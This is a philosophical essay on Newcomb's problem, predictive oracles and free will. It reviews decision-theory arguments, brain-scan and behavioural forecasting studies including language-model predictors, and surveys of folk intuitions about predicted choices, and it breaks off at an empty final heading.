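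An oracle that sees the future doesn't always bring the theories together. In another case in Gallow, it is Christmas Eve, and there is one gift under the tree for you and one for your sister. One contains the year's best toy and the other a lump of coal, and you have a purely decorative sticker to put on one of them. An oracle who has seen tomorrow tells you that the gift with the sticker will contain the toy. According to evidential decision theory, you should put the sticker on your own gift. According to causal decision theory, it doesn't matter where you put it, because Santa packed the gifts without consulting the oracle. Price disagrees about the causal facts, holding that by putting the sticker on your gift you would cause Santa to have given you the toy, a claim most people will find hard to believe.

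### Can you choose if the Being cannot be wrong?

Some papers deal specifically with the perfect predictor, including Hubin and Ross's *Newcomb's perfect predictor* (1985) and Jordan Howard Sobel's *Infallible predictors* (1988). The complaint about this case is that once a Being that cannot be wrong has made its prediction, only one choice is left, so it seems pointless to ask what you should do.

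Fischer (2001), reviewing a later book by Sobel, defends an unusual view he first put forward in the 1990s. He thinks you should take both boxes if the Being is merely unerring and one box if it is infallible. He assumes that you can do only what is compatible with everything that has already happened. Suppose an unerring Being predicted one box. You can still take both, in which case it makes its first mistake and you get $1,001,000. Taking both is therefore better whatever it predicted. If the Being is infallible, you can't take both after it has predicted one, so you can't get the extra $1,000 and the dominance argument fails. You don't know which choice is open to you, but you do know that you would be far better off if it were the one-box choice, so Fischer concludes that taking one box is rational.

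Sobel thought it very strange to talk about what it is rational to choose when "one has no choice". He compared the situation to leaving a room by one of two doors when you know that one is sealed but not which. You can wonder which door you will leave by, and hope it is the one with the better prize behind it, but you can't decide. He also thought that Fischer's principle should make *any* choice rational by default, because your only option is automatically your best one.

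Fischer replies that you can make a choice even when only one option is open to you. Someone facing the two doors can still consider the reasons for each and conclude that one would be better. This is true, but I think the boxes support him better than the doors do. If you pick the sealed door, it won't open. With the boxes, whichever option you settle on will turn out to be the one that was open, so you always get to carry out your decision. That makes thinking about it worthwhile, but it won't satisfy anyone who believes that a free choice requires two open options, because Fischer agrees that you have only one.

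His advice also depends on the Being being unable to err, which you could not learn from any record of correct predictions. Arif Ahmed argues in *Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem* that it is irrational to think it matters whether the Being is certain to be right, and he attributes the thought to a well-known cognitive illusion. The average payoffs don't change suddenly. When the Being's accuracy rises from 99% to 100%, the average payoff for taking one box rises from $990,000 to $1,000,000, and the average for taking both falls from $11,000 to $1,000. If you choose by averages, the case for one box was already overwhelming at 99%, and if you don't, it is hard to see why the last 1% should persuade you. Ahmed means a Being that is in fact certain to be right, so Fischer could accept all this and still treat a Being that *could not* be wrong differently.

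### Knowing what you are going to do

If the Being can predict you, perhaps you can predict yourself. Levi held that you can't do so while you are deliberating. On his view, if you are still deciding between tea and coffee, you can't sensibly say that you are 70% likely to have tea.

This matters to causal decision theory, whose advice sometimes depends on what you expect to do. In a well-known example by Allan Gibbard and William Harper, you must travel to Aleppo or Damascus, and Death is waiting in whichever city he predicted you would visit. He is hardly ever wrong. If you are 70% sure you will go to Aleppo, Death is probably there, so you should go to Damascus. But once you have decided on Damascus, Death is probably there instead, so you should go to Aleppo. Gallow regards this wavering as a fault in the theory, though he thinks it gets something right, because whichever city you go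 to, the other one would have saved your life. Levi's view would stop the wavering before it started, since you couldn't have the 70% to begin with. (It makes no difference to Newcomb's problem, where both boxes are worth $1,000 more than one whatever you expect to do.)

But people do predict their own decisions. Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, discusses cases in which you are certain you will do something you also think you should do, such as accepting a job or marrying your partner. To address the objection that you are certain only because you have already decided, Hieronymi imagines that you are still wondering whether to adopt a child. Your best friend, who knows you very well, is sure that you will, and you believe her. You still have to think it over, because you don't yet see the reasons as clearly as your friend expects you to. As you come to see them, your confidence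 in her prediction will only grow. You never have to forget the prediction in order to decide.

Hieronymi argues against the Kantian idea that we predict and decide from two separate points of view, but her example also counts against Levi. She thinks the mistake is to confuse what is certain with what you can't affect. Suppose a genetic condition gives you a 30% chance of a fatal illness, and nothing you do will change that. The outcome is uncertain, but there is nothing to decide. The adoption is certain, but it depends entirely on your decision.

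Hieronymi agrees with Levi that a prediction can't make your decision for you. If you expect to lose a tennis match because your opponent is better, you have not decided to lose it. Evidence that you will do something is usually no reason to do it, which limits how far an oracle's prediction can excuse anyone. She borrows an example from Stephen White about Pierre, who knows he is bad at keeping secrets. When a friend tells him something embarrassing, Pierre reasons that he will let it out sooner or later, so he may as well do it now and impress the popular crowd. He is probably right about himself, but he is still behaving badly. If he expects to blurt it out later, when it would do much more damage, telling someone now might be the best he can manage. So he may take his weakness into account, but he may not treat it as an opportunity to enjoy what a better friend would have to give up.

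### When an oracle gives you news of the outcome

Suppose an oracle who has seen what happens tells you that a fair coin will land tails, and you can pay $50 for a bet that pays $150 if it lands heads. You should refuse, because the coin will land tails whether or not you bet. Gallow points out that some versions of causal decision theory get this wrong because they use only the coin's 50% chance of heads, which gives the bet an expected profit of $25. He thinks the theory should hold fixed everything your choice doesn't affect, including how the coin will actually land.

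Your choice can still affect an outcome that the oracle has predicted. Suppose you are a pauper whom the prince is sending into battle tomorrow. Your chance of surviving is 10% without armour and 90% with it, but armour would cost your life's savings. The oracle says that you will survive. This doesn't mean that you would survive without armour, since she may have seen you survive *because* you bought it. If you value your life at ten times your savings, causal decision theory says to buy the armour if you think there is more than a one-in-five chance that you will buy it, and otherwise not to. Gallow dislikes advice that depends on what you expect to do, as he did in the case of Death. He still thinks the theory is right about what each choice would do. If you buy the armour, it probably saves your life, and if you don't, you turn out not to have needed it.

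The oracle might even tell you her prediction. Say you can have $1 or $100, and she tells you that you will take the $1. Gallow thinks you should take the $100. If you take the $1 and protest that you knew you would, he would answer that a choice can be known without being inevitable. Knowing that you will sleep through an important meeting doesn't excuse sleeping through it either. You knew you would take the $1 only because you were going to take it. If you had taken the $100, it would have been false that you would take the $1, so you couldn't have known it. An incompatibilist might object that this assumes you could have taken the $100, which is the point in dispute. But it does show that getting from "she knew" to "I had to" takes a further argument.

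### Are the two camps talking about different choices?

Some writers think that one-boxers and two-boxers don't really disagree, because they have different ideas of what a choice is. Wolpert and Benford describe two games. In the first, the Being controls how closely its predictions match people's choices, and you control how likely you are to take each option, so you should take one box. In the second, the Being controls only how likely it is to make each prediction, and you control how likely you are to take each option regardless of what it predicted, so you should take both. They prove that nobody can play both games at once. For example, if you take both boxes three times out of four whatever the Being has predicted, its best policy is to predict "both" every time, and it can't be right more than 75% of the time. Your freedom in the second game therefore limits how accurate the Being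 can be. They conclude that the problem is badly specified, and that you can see this without considering the Being's accuracy or defining free will.

In *Contingent free choice*, Fourny (2019) does attribute the disagreement between one-boxers and two-boxers to free will. A choice is "independently" free if it has no connection with anything it couldn't have caused, including an earlier prediction. It is "contingently" free if you could have chosen otherwise, even though the past might then have been different too. Two-boxers assume the first kind of freedom and one-boxers the second, so in his view both reason correctly.

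He illustrates contingent freedom with a baker, Peter, who can give Mary a loaf in the hope that she will pay for it. If he keeps the loaf, neither gains anything. If she takes it and pays, each gains 1. If she takes it without paying, she gains 2 and he loses 1. On the usual assumptions of game theory, Mary won't pay, and Peter knows this, so he keeps the loaf. But suppose Peter is a perfect predictor and would have been one whatever Mary chose. If she weren't going to pay, he would have known and kept the loaf. So if she has the loaf, she pays for it. This is hard to believe, because Mary is standing in the shop with the bread in her hand, and it seems that she could walk out without paying.

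I don't think either account describes what most two-boxers have in mind. A two-boxer can agree that your choice is closely connected with the Being's prediction, since both depend on what you were like yesterday. He denies only that the prediction would have been different if you had chosen differently. Gallow, for example, thinks free choices have earlier causes and can be predicted from them. That rules out Fourny's independent freedom, but Gallow still sides with the theory on which you should take both boxes.

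Gallow also discusses an older attempt to turn the dispute into one about the will. Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour suggested in 1994 that causal decision theorists think of a choice as something that breaks into the normal course of events from outside. Such a choice would tell you nothing about what the Being did yesterday, so even someone who goes by the evidence would take both boxes. Gallow accepts this, but the sticker case shows that it doesn't settle the dispute. Even if your will breaks into the course of events when you place the sticker, the oracle has seen the result, so putting the sticker on your own gift is still good news about the toy. The two sides still disagree about whether good news is a reason to act.

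Determinism raises the same dispute without a predictor. Suppose you are sure that determinism is true, and someone offers you a choice of two bets on the statement "The state of the world a thousand years ago, together with the laws of nature, settled that you would take the second bet." The first bet wins $10 if the statement is true and loses $1 if it is false. The second wins $1 if it is true and loses $10 if it is false. Whatever the world was like a thousand years ago, the first bet leaves you $9 better off than the second. Yet everyone who takes the first bet loses $1, and everyone who takes the second wins $1. Ahmed has used cases of this kind against causal decision theory. A causal decision theorist has to say that you should take the first bet, even though you will lose, because your choice can't change the distant past. Van Inwagen's consequence argument also relies on the idea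 that you can't change the distant past.

Your choice of boxes bears on free will through your reasons for it. If you take one box because you think the million would not have been there had you taken both, you have rejected the idea that everything about the past is fixed. You can answer the argument from prediction by rejecting the same idea, as Craig does. If you take one box just because it would be good news, you haven't committed yourself to anything about the past. No number of games would show who was right, because one-boxers and two-boxers expect the same payouts from each choice. Asimov wanted to take both boxes to affirm free will, but a determinist may take both too.

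## How well can human choices be forecast?

In Newcomb's problem, taking one box is the better choice on average even if the predictor is right only slightly more than half the time. Real forecasters can reach that accuracy, even for choices people make for no particular reason. An oracle that correctly predicted what you chose for breakfast every day for years would be far more accurate than that.

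An accuracy figure means little by itself. The man across the road, who writes "tea" every night, was right on 93% of mornings last year because he knew one habit, and no brain scanner described below is as accurate. To judge a forecaster, you need to know what information it had, how far ahead of the choice it had that information, and how often you would be right by always giving the most common answer. You also need to know whether it was tested on held-out data, since anyone can fit a rule to choices they have already seen.

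### Libet's clock

In 1983, in the best-known brain experiment on free will, the neuroscientist Benjamin Libet and his colleagues asked people to watch a clock, flex a wrist whenever they felt like it, and note when they felt the urge. According to Shepherd (2015), in *Scientific Challenges to Free Will and Moral Responsibility*, people reported the urge about 200 milliseconds before they moved, but the readiness potential, a pattern of electrical brain activity that usually precedes movement, began about 550 milliseconds before. Libet concluded that the brain starts preparing to act at least 350 milliseconds before the person is aware of it.

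Libet started from movements that had happened and looked at the brain activity before them, so his result was not a forecast. Aaronson points out that Libet had no adequate measure of how often the readiness potential built up without a movement following, which Libet acknowledged. If this happens often, an oracle that relied on the signal would predict many movements that never occurred.

Aaron Schurger and colleagues later proposed that the early part of the signal is mostly noise. In the week before a share's price reaches a record high, it is nearly always rising, although nobody was preparing a record. In the same way, brain activity may drift up and down at random, and a person with no reason to move at one moment rather than another moves when it drifts past a threshold. On this account, the decision comes when the activity crosses the threshold, which is about when people say they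 decided. Shepherd also describes an experiment by Han-Gue Jo and colleagues in which an expert meditator noticed the urge to flex and then put off flexing for as long as possible. The usual potential came before the urge, but the meditator waited up to three seconds to move. This was only one person, but the result suggests that the signal may prepare an urge that someone can still refuse.

The lab setting also makes the movement easy to predict. *Clarifying the nature of stochastic fluctuations and accumulation processes in spontaneous movements* notes that participants understand they should move without waiting too long and avoid any rhythm. A more interesting question, then, is whether brain scans can predict which of two things someone will do.

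### Seven seconds before a button press

In *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain* (2008), Soon, Brass and colleagues tested how well human choices can be forecast. Participants lay in a scanner that measures blood oxygen in the brain and watched a stream of letters that changed every half second. When they felt the urge, they pressed a button with their left or right index finger. Afterwards they picked out the letter that had been on the screen when they decided. On average they pressed about 22 seconds into each trial, and in 88.6% of cases they said they had decided within the last second before moving.

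The researchers trained a program to recognise the patterns of brain activity that came before left and right presses, then tested it on presses it had not seen. Patterns in the frontopolar cortex, at the very front of the brain, carried information about the choice seven seconds before people said they had made it. Blood oxygen lags behind neural activity, so the researchers estimated that the true lead was up to ten seconds. The program was right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Activity in other regions, which help to prepare movements, gave some indication of *when* a person would press, up to five seconds ahead.

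The researchers analysed the scans after the sessions, so no machine announced anybody's choice seven seconds ahead. By then they knew which button each person had pressed and could balance the numbers of left and right presses. That is a legitimate way to look for information in the brain, but it is easier than recording a prediction before the person chooses.

The scanner is also a poor instrument. In the same experiment, scans of the areas that control the fingers identified which button a person had pressed at most about 75% of the time, even four to six seconds after the decision, when a video of the person's hands would have shown it every time. So the scanner probably accounts for some of the 40% of upcoming presses that the program predicted wrongly.

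Shepherd expects better technology to raise the accuracy. So far the results have been mixed. Bode and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2011 with a stronger scanner and more detailed images of the front of the brain, and predicted choices with 57% accuracy (*Tracking the Unconscious Generation of Free Decisions Using Ultra-High Field fMRI*). Soon's group then asked people to choose between adding and subtracting two numbers, a more abstract choice than left or right, and predicted the choice about 59% of the time, up to four seconds ahead.

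Jeay Bizot (2023) recorded electrical activity instead. In one condition, people waited until the last possible moment to decide what to do. Their brains still showed preparation a second or more before the press, but a program could not predict their choice better than chance until just before the movement. This suggests that the activity Libet found can be a sign that a movement is coming without indicating which one. The finding doesn't refute the scanner results, because the two methods pick up different things.

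Errors in analysis can also make choices look more predictable than they are. In Scientific American's *Neuroscientists Should Set a High Bar for Evidence against Free Will*, Schurger, Adina Roskies and Uri Maoz warn that some digital filters smear a recording in time, so that information from after a given moment leaks into the record of that moment. A program that works on such data is partly using information about the outcome it is supposed to predict, so some of its success is not forecasting.

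### What the last press gives away

Lages and Jaworska (2012), in *How Predictable are "Spontaneous Decisions" and "Hidden Intentions"?*, tested how well choices could be predicted without a scanner. They gave 20 students in Glasgow the same task with the letters and the two buttons, then trained a similar kind of program to predict each press from the previous one alone. They trained it on nine tenths of each person's presses, tested it on the rest, and repeated this with different divisions.

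Soon's group had kept only people who pressed left and right about equally often, which excluded 24 of 36. When Lages and Jaworska applied the same rule, 12 of their students remained, and the program was right 61.6% of the time, so the last press predicted the next one as well as the scan had. When they included all but one student, whose presses were too lopsided to train on, accuracy fell to 55.4%, which is not clearly better than chance in a group that small. In a second experiment, on choosing between addition and subtraction, the previous choice correctly predicted the next one 64.1% of the time. An earlier scanner study of that task had reached 71% from one brain region and 61% from another.

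The trick works because people are bad at being random. Lages, Boyle and Jaworska (2013), in *Flipping a coin in your head without monitoring outcomes?*, illustrate this with ten choices between adding (A) and subtracting (S):

S, A, A, A, S, A, S, A, S, S

The sequence looks fair because it has five A's and five S's. But three of the five choices that follow an A are S, and three of the four that follow an S are A. Someone who always predicts a switch is therefore right six times out of nine and, with a coin toss for the first choice, can expect to be right 65% of the time overall. This example is not a forecast, because you could find some such pattern in almost any ten choices after the event. But people asked to produce random sequences do typically switch about 60% of the time. A forecaster who knew this and nothing else about you could predict a switch on every trial and match the scanner's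 accuracy.

In *Predictive brain signals best predict upcoming and not previous choices*, Soon, Allefeld and colleagues (2014) report that the scans that predicted the next press contained no detectable information about the previous one. They argue from this that the scans were not just picking up traces of the previous press. In their data, the previous press did predict the next about 62–64% of the time, but that is a weak link. If the scans contained only traces of the previous press, a program would have to read them very precisely to predict the next press usefully, and it would then identify the previous press much better than the next.

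This is a good answer to the charge that the result was an artefact, but it leaves the scanner with little advantage as an oracle, because someone can predict just as well by hand from a list of earlier presses. Aaronson suggested a direct contest between scans and a well-designed program that uses only the earlier presses. Beating 50% in such a contest would not be enough by the standard of the 2013 commentary, because a forecaster should have to predict better than a person's habits already allow.

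### What 60% is worth

There is a standard way to measure how much a forecast tells you. An even choice between two options contains one bit of information, so you need one bit to be certain of the answer. If a forecaster is right with probability *p*, whichever option the person takes, its forecast supplies

1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*) bits.

At 50% accuracy, this comes to zero. At 60%, *p* log₂ *p* is about −0.442 and the other term is about −0.529, which leaves 0.029. So a forecaster that is right 60% of the time supplies only about 0.03 of the one bit you need, even though its accuracy is a fifth of the way from guessing to certainty.

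| Accuracy on an even choice | Bits supplied, out of 1 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.03 |
| 70% | 0.12 |
| 90% | 0.53 |
| 99% | 0.92 |

Soon's group also measured their participants' habits in bits. Perfectly random presses would each provide one bit of new information, and their participants' presses provided about 0.95. Anyone with a record of the earlier presses could in principle have obtained the other 0.05. A forecaster who is right 63% of the time supplies about that much information, which fits the accuracy the group got by predicting each press from the previous one.

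### Programs that play against you

Half a century earlier, in the 1950s, David Hagelbarger and Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories had each built a machine that exploited these habits to play matching pennies. You and the machine each secretly choose heads or tails, and the machine wins if the choices match. It can win more than half the time only by predicting your choices.

*On Hagelbarger's and Shannon's matching pennies playing machines* (Breazu, Volovici and colleagues, 2020) explains how Shannon's machine worked. It recorded whether you had won or lost each of the last two rounds, and whether you had switched sides between them, which gave eight possible situations. For each situation, it stored what you had done the last two times you were in it. Suppose you have lost, switched, and lost again. If you switched again both of the last two times this happened, the machine predicts that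 you will switch now. If you switched once and stayed once, it makes no prediction and plays at random.

Shannon's machine was simpler than Hagelbarger's and used about half as many relays, but it won by about 55 to 45 when the two played several thousand games. Breazu's group rebuilt both as software and got almost the same margin over games of 100 rounds. They also wrote a program that looks for longer patterns, which beat both machines and usually beat people. They published no scores against people because the results varied so much from one person to the next. Boing Boing's *Can you beat this mind reading machine invented in 1953* (2023) calls Shannon's game very difficult to beat, but you can expect to draw with it by tossing a coin for each choice, as in the bet about which side of the bed you get out of.

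Aaronson wrote a similar program years ago. It invited people to press G or H in any order they liked, and it predicted each key before they pressed it. If someone had just pressed GGGH, for example, it checked whether G or H had more often followed GGGH before. It was regularly right about 70% of the time. That is higher than the 60% achieved with a scanner, but the two tests are not quite comparable, since people tapping keys have less time between choices to forget what they did last.

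Tabatabaeian, Pilkington and Dale (2015) tried to predict choices in Newcomb's problem. In *Real-world implementation of Newcomb’s thought experiment, using mouse-tracking techniques*, they recorded how people moved a computer mouse while reading about the problem and while choosing. From these movements the researchers predicted the decision with 73% accuracy before people made it. The movements also seemed to show people wavering between the two options.

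This is the nearest thing to Nozick's Being that anyone has built. If it were right 73% of the time about both kinds of chooser, one-boxers would average $730,000 and two-boxers $271,000. But the 73% is hard to judge, because people don't divide evenly over Newcomb's problem. Among the readers who wrote to Gardner and chose a side, always guessing "one box" would have been right 71% of the time. The published abstract doesn't give the split among the participants or indicate that the researchers tested the method on people whose data it wasn't built on, so the mouse data may have improved on guessing by a lot or by almost nothing.

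### A model trained on ten million choices

All these forecasters learned about one person at a time, or used one fact about people in general. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025), Binz and colleagues instead combined the results of 160 psychology experiments, in which more than 60,000 people had made more than ten million choices. They wrote the results out as text and trained Meta's large language model Llama to predict what each person chose. They called the trained model Centaur.

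The researchers kept back a tenth of the participants in each experiment for testing. Centaur predicted these people's choices better than the untrained Llama did, and in almost every experiment it also beat the mathematical models psychologists had designed for the specific task. On a typical choice, it gave a probability of about 64% to the option the person took, compared with about 57% for the specialised models. These figures average over tasks with different numbers of options, so they can't be compared directly with the 60% for two buttons. Centaur also did better than Llama on experiments that were not in its training data, including familiar tasks with a new cover story and a new kind of reasoning task.

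Centaur is given a person's earlier choices when it predicts the next one. The last button press alone reveals a lot, so some of Centaur's success may not come from understanding the task. Wei Liu and Nai Ding tested this in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025) by removing the instructions from several tasks or replacing them with an order to pick a particular letter. A forecaster who understood the new instructions would have expected people to obey them. Centaur still predicted the original choices better than Llama did, and in some tasks better than the specialised models. It seems to have learned a good deal about which answers people tend to give after which others. That helps with forecasting, but it is not the same as knowing why people give those answers.

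In *Not yet AlphaFold for the mind* (2025), Sabrina Namazova and colleagues found a related weakness in Centaur. When it went through whole experiments by itself, building on its own earlier choices instead of a real person's, its behaviour differed systematically from people's. So it predicts a person's next choice well when it can see their earlier ones, but it is a poor stand-in for that person. Predicting the next choice could be enough for an oracle that forecasts your breakfast one day at a time, but not for one that works by running a copy of you.

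### Has the model read the answer?

Unlike Shannon's relays, language models learn from enormous quantities of text, which may include the journal article that reports the experiment. A model may therefore be recalling what the participants did rather than predicting it. Keeping some participants out of the training data doesn't prevent this if the model was already trained on the published results.

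The safest way to check that a model isn't recalling published results is to test it on results that were unpublished when its training ended. Luke Hewitt and colleagues did this in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024). They collected 70 US survey experiments with more than 100,000 participants in total and asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to estimate the effect of each treatment. The correlation between its estimates and the real effects was 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect match in pattern. It was 0.90 for the experiments whose results were still unpublished and so could not have been in the training data. If the model had been relying on memory, it should have done worse on those.

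This is strong evidence that the forecasts were genuine, but they were only about averages. Someone can know that a leaflet will persuade 4% more people to recycle without knowing whether it will persuade you. Similarly, insurers can predict quite accurately how many of their customers will crash next year, but hardly ever which ones.

### How often people agree with themselves

Even a very good forecaster faces a limit if people are inconsistent. Joon Sung Park and colleagues measured this inconsistency in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024). They interviewed 1,052 Americans about their lives for two hours each, then had a language model use each transcript to answer survey questions as that person would. The model matched the person's real answers about 69% of the time. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers only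 about 81% of the time. The researchers therefore describe the model as 85% as accurate as people are at reproducing their own answers (69 divided by 81).

A forecaster might do better than 81%, because your answer on one day is an imperfect guide to what you usually say. Suppose you gave your usual answer to every yes-or-no question 89.4% of the time and the other answer the rest. You would repeat yourself on about 81% of questions (0.894² + 0.106²), but someone who knew your usual answers would be right 89.4% of the time. If you instead always gave the same answer to 62% of the questions and answered the other 38% at random, you would still repeat yourself 81% of the time, but nobody could beat 81% by knowing your usual answers. So for yes-or-no questions the limit lies somewhere between 81% and about 89%.

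How consistently you answer the same question twice limits the accuracy of a forecaster who knows only the things about you that stay the same. If you changed your answer because you had just read an alarming news story, an oracle that knew about the story could do better. An oracle that has seen which answer you gave isn't limited by your consistency at all.

### What the oracle would have to add

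The table puts the measured forecasters together. The last column gives the score that each one has to beat.

| Forecaster | What it had | When it had it | Tested on held-out choices? | Accuracy | Score to beat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soon and colleagues | Brain scans | About 7 seconds before the reported decision | Yes | About 60% | 50% by guessing, or about 62% from the last press |
| Lages and Jaworska | The previous press | From the previous press onwards | Yes | 61.6%, or 55.4% with nearly everyone included | 50% |
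| Aaronson's program | All earlier key presses | Just before each press | Yes | About 70% | 50% |
| Tabatabaeian and colleagues | Mouse movements | Before the decision | Not stated | 73% | About 71%, if people split as Gardner's readers did |
| Park's simulated people | A two-hour interview | Before it answered the survey | Yes | About 69% | No single figure; people match themselves 81% of the time |

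The scores are low partly because of the choices researchers study. Nobody has a reason to prefer the left button, and the instructions ask people to be spontaneous, so a forecaster has little to work with except people's habits. Most of daily life is easier to predict. You can predict that a friend will brush her teeth tonight without looking at her brain. Schurger, Roskies and Maoz point out that the decisions that matter most to people, such as whether to marry or change careers, are also the hardest to study. Researchers can't have someone repeat the same decision about marriage 32 times, as Lages and Jaworska could with the two buttons. So there is hardly any evidence about how predictable such decisions are for an individual, and an average over button presses is a bad guide to them.

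To predict 1,000 button presses correctly in an experiment like Soon's, the oracle next door would need 1,000 bits of information if left and right were equally likely each time. A forecaster with 60% accuracy supplies about 29. That forecaster would get 20 presses in a row right only about once in 27,000 attempts, and Aaronson's program, at 70%, would do so about once in 1,250. Low scores like these don't show that the choices were open, but they help in judging a perfect record. A decent forecaster could correctly predict 1,000 breakfasts for a person of very regular habits, but 1,000 correct predictions of button presses by people trying to be spontaneous would be so far beyond any known forecaster that the first thing to check would be whether somebody had been watching their hands.

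## Do people think a predicted choice is unfree, and how do they act when predicted?

No forecaster comes close to predicting 1,000 spontaneous button presses correctly, so researchers who want to know how people would view a perfect predictor have to ask them to imagine one. According to Eddy Nahmias in *Folk Fears about Freedom and Responsibility*, philosophers often claimed that ordinary people see an obvious conflict between determinism and free will, and that compatibilists therefore had to explain it away. Their only evidence, if they offered any, was their own intuitions, so Nahmias and three colleagues asked students who had never studied free will.

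### The bank robber and the supercomputer

Inarimori, Honma and Miyazono (2024) retell the story the students read in *Do we have (in)compatibilist intuitions?*, a review of this research. A supercomputer knows all the laws of nature and the current state of everything in the world. In March 2150, twenty years before Jeremy Hall is born, it deduces that he will rob Fidelity Bank at 6 p.m. on 26 January 2195. He robs the bank at the predicted time. Of the students who read this, 83% thought he deserved blame. In another version he saves a child, and 88% thought he deserved praise. Most also agreed that he acted of his own free will.

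Most of the students, though, thought no such computer was possible, and in a pilot study some gave as their reason that Jeremy must have free will. The researchers therefore let everyone say whether the computer was possible, then told them to suppose it existed anyway. But someone who thinks a story is impossible may be unable to suppose it, and may simply judge Jeremy as they would any other bank robber.

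A student might also think that the computer could be right about Jeremy even if nothing had settled what he would do, so the researchers wrote another story without an oracle. Fred and Barney are identical twins in a world where genes and environment completely cause people's beliefs and values. The selfish Jerksons adopt Fred, who grows up to care about money above all, and the kindly Kindersons adopt Barney, who grows up honest. When Fred did something wrong, 60% of students blamed him, and when Barney did something right, 64% praised him. These are smaller majorities than in Jeremy's story. Perhaps people think a bad upbringing excuses more than a correct prediction does, but the two stories also differ in other ways.

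Shaun Nichols and Joshua Knobe got the opposite answer by asking a more general question. They described a universe in which past events completely cause everything that happens, and asked whether anyone there could be fully morally responsible. About 86% said no. But when they described a particular man in that universe, who burns down his house with his wife and three children inside so that he can be with his secretary, 72% said he was fully responsible.

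Nichols and Knobe suspected that anger was distorting the second answer. In a further experiment, only 23% of participants held a tax cheat in the deterministic universe responsible, compared with 64% for a man who sexually assaulted a stranger. Later work suggests that anger matters less. A meta-analysis found that emotional content had only a small effect, and patients with a form of dementia that dulls emotional reactions still blamed particular wrongdoers.

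### Jill and the brain scanner

In a later study, *It's OK if 'my brain made me do it'*, Nahmias, Shepard and Reuter (2014) replaced the supercomputer with a brain scanner. They concluded that perfect prediction from brain activity does not threaten free will as most people understand it. In the story, a woman named Jill wears a lightweight brain-scanning cap for a month. Neuroscientists use the scans to predict every decision she makes with 100% accuracy, before she is aware of it, but they cannot change anything in her brain. On election day they predict that she will vote for Smith for President and Green for Governor, and she does. Sometimes she tries to trick them by changing her mind at the last second, and they predict that too.

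In *A Naturalistic Vision of Free Will*, Nahmias and Thompson report that 91% of 122 students agreed that Jill acted of her own free will when she voted for Governor, and 90% agreed that she was responsible for her vote. Only 12% agreed that people would not have free will if the technology existed. This time, 80% also agreed that such a scanner could exist one day.

Another 166 people read a version in which the neuroscientists could also alter Jill's brain activity and change her decisions without her noticing. When the neuroscientists did this, 80% said that she lacked free will. When they could have done it but left her alone, 74% said that she voted freely, compared with 91% in the first version. They did no more to her in this case than in the first version, but, like the neurosurgeon Black, they could have intervened, and that seems to have led some people to consider her less free.

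Nahmias and Thompson think that people refuse to hold someone responsible when they believe her behaviour was fully caused by things other than her reasons. Only 21% of the students thought that Jill's reasons had no effect on what she did, and those students also tended to deny that she had free will. In an earlier experiment, Nahmias and two other colleagues described people whose acts had deterministic causes. Readers attributed more free will to them when the causes were thoughts, desires and plans than when they were chemical reactions and neural processes. These results fit the view that people act freely when they act on their own reasons.

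### Could Jill have surprised the scientists?

Rose, Buckwalter and Nichols (2015), in *Neuroscientific Prediction and the Intrusion of Intuitive Metaphysics*, suspected that people call Jill free because they don't accept that the scanner is perfect. They gave the same story to a new group with extra questions. Again nearly everyone who read about prediction without manipulation, 94%, said that she chose freely. But 69% of those people also said that Jill could have voted for someone other than Green after the pattern of brain activity had occurred, and 84% said that she could have changed her mind once she became aware of what she was going to do. If the scanner never fails, the pattern should have ruled this out. Rose and colleagues concluded that people were bringing their own belief in undetermined choices into the story, so the Jill they judged could still prove the neuroscientists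 wrong.

This is less decisive than it looks, because "could" can be read conditionally, as Hume read it. On that reading, people can say that Jill could have voted for someone else and still believe the scanner is never wrong, because if she had chosen differently, the scanner would have shown a different pattern.

Rose and colleagues tried to rule out this reading in an experiment with 68 people. In the story they used, Jill chooses which hand to press a button with and presses with her left. They asked whether someone with *exactly the same* brain activity as Jill could still decide to use the right hand. The average answer was 5.2 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). This is much better evidence for their suspicion, because people who agree are saying that the scan doesn't settle the choice. In another experiment, they asked how likely Jill would be to make the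 same choice if the universe were recreated as it was just before she decided. The answers also suggested that many people took the choice to be open.

Their results with the button do not all agree, however. In an earlier experiment with the same story, 97% said that Jill chose her hand freely, but only 24% of these people thought that she could have used her right hand instead after the brain pattern occurred. The other three quarters seem to have accepted that her choice was settled by then, and still called her free. Yet 62% of the same group said that she could have changed her mind when she later became aware of her decision. So at least 38% said both that she could no longer use her right hand and that she could a few seconds later.

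Many people probably have no settled theory for these surveys to find. Nahmias and Thompson describe ordinary thinking about the mind as "theory-lite", meaning that people are sure that they and others make choices for reasons but have few firm views about what underlies those choices. If that is right, small changes in a question could easily change people's answers.

### What the surveys can show

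Inarimori and colleagues conclude that the evidence is mixed and doesn't definitely support either the claim that most people are natural compatibilists or its opposite. Where people live makes little difference. In the United States, India, Hong Kong and Colombia, between 63% and 75% gave the incompatibilist answer to the general question about a deterministic universe. People in 20 countries generally gave compatibilist answers when another team described a particular wrongdoer to them.

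Adam Feltz and his colleagues offer the more dismissive explanation that many people attribute free will no matter what happens in a story, even to someone whose act was fated to happen whatever the person wanted or decided. Most people did deny that Jill was free when the neuroscientists changed her vote, which counts against the strongest version of this explanation. But background beliefs clearly matter. According to *Folk Intuitions and the Conditional Ability to Do Otherwise*, most people start out believing that the world is not deterministic, and often find descriptions of determinism implausible or even impossible.

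Even if future surveys settled what most people think, they could not show whether the argument that prediction rules out freedom is sound. A poll cannot establish whether the past is fixed or whether an oracle could be infallible. Surveys bear more directly on the premise that a free choice requires the ability to do otherwise, because that is partly a claim about what "free" means. If ordinary speakers call Jill free while accepting that she could not have done anything else, a philosopher who says she is unfree must either be using the word in a special sense or have an argument that ordinary speakers have missed. Nahmias and his colleagues ask only that a theory of freedom that conflicts with common intuitions explain why those intuitions are wrong and why people have them.

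### Newcomb's problem with a pretend AI

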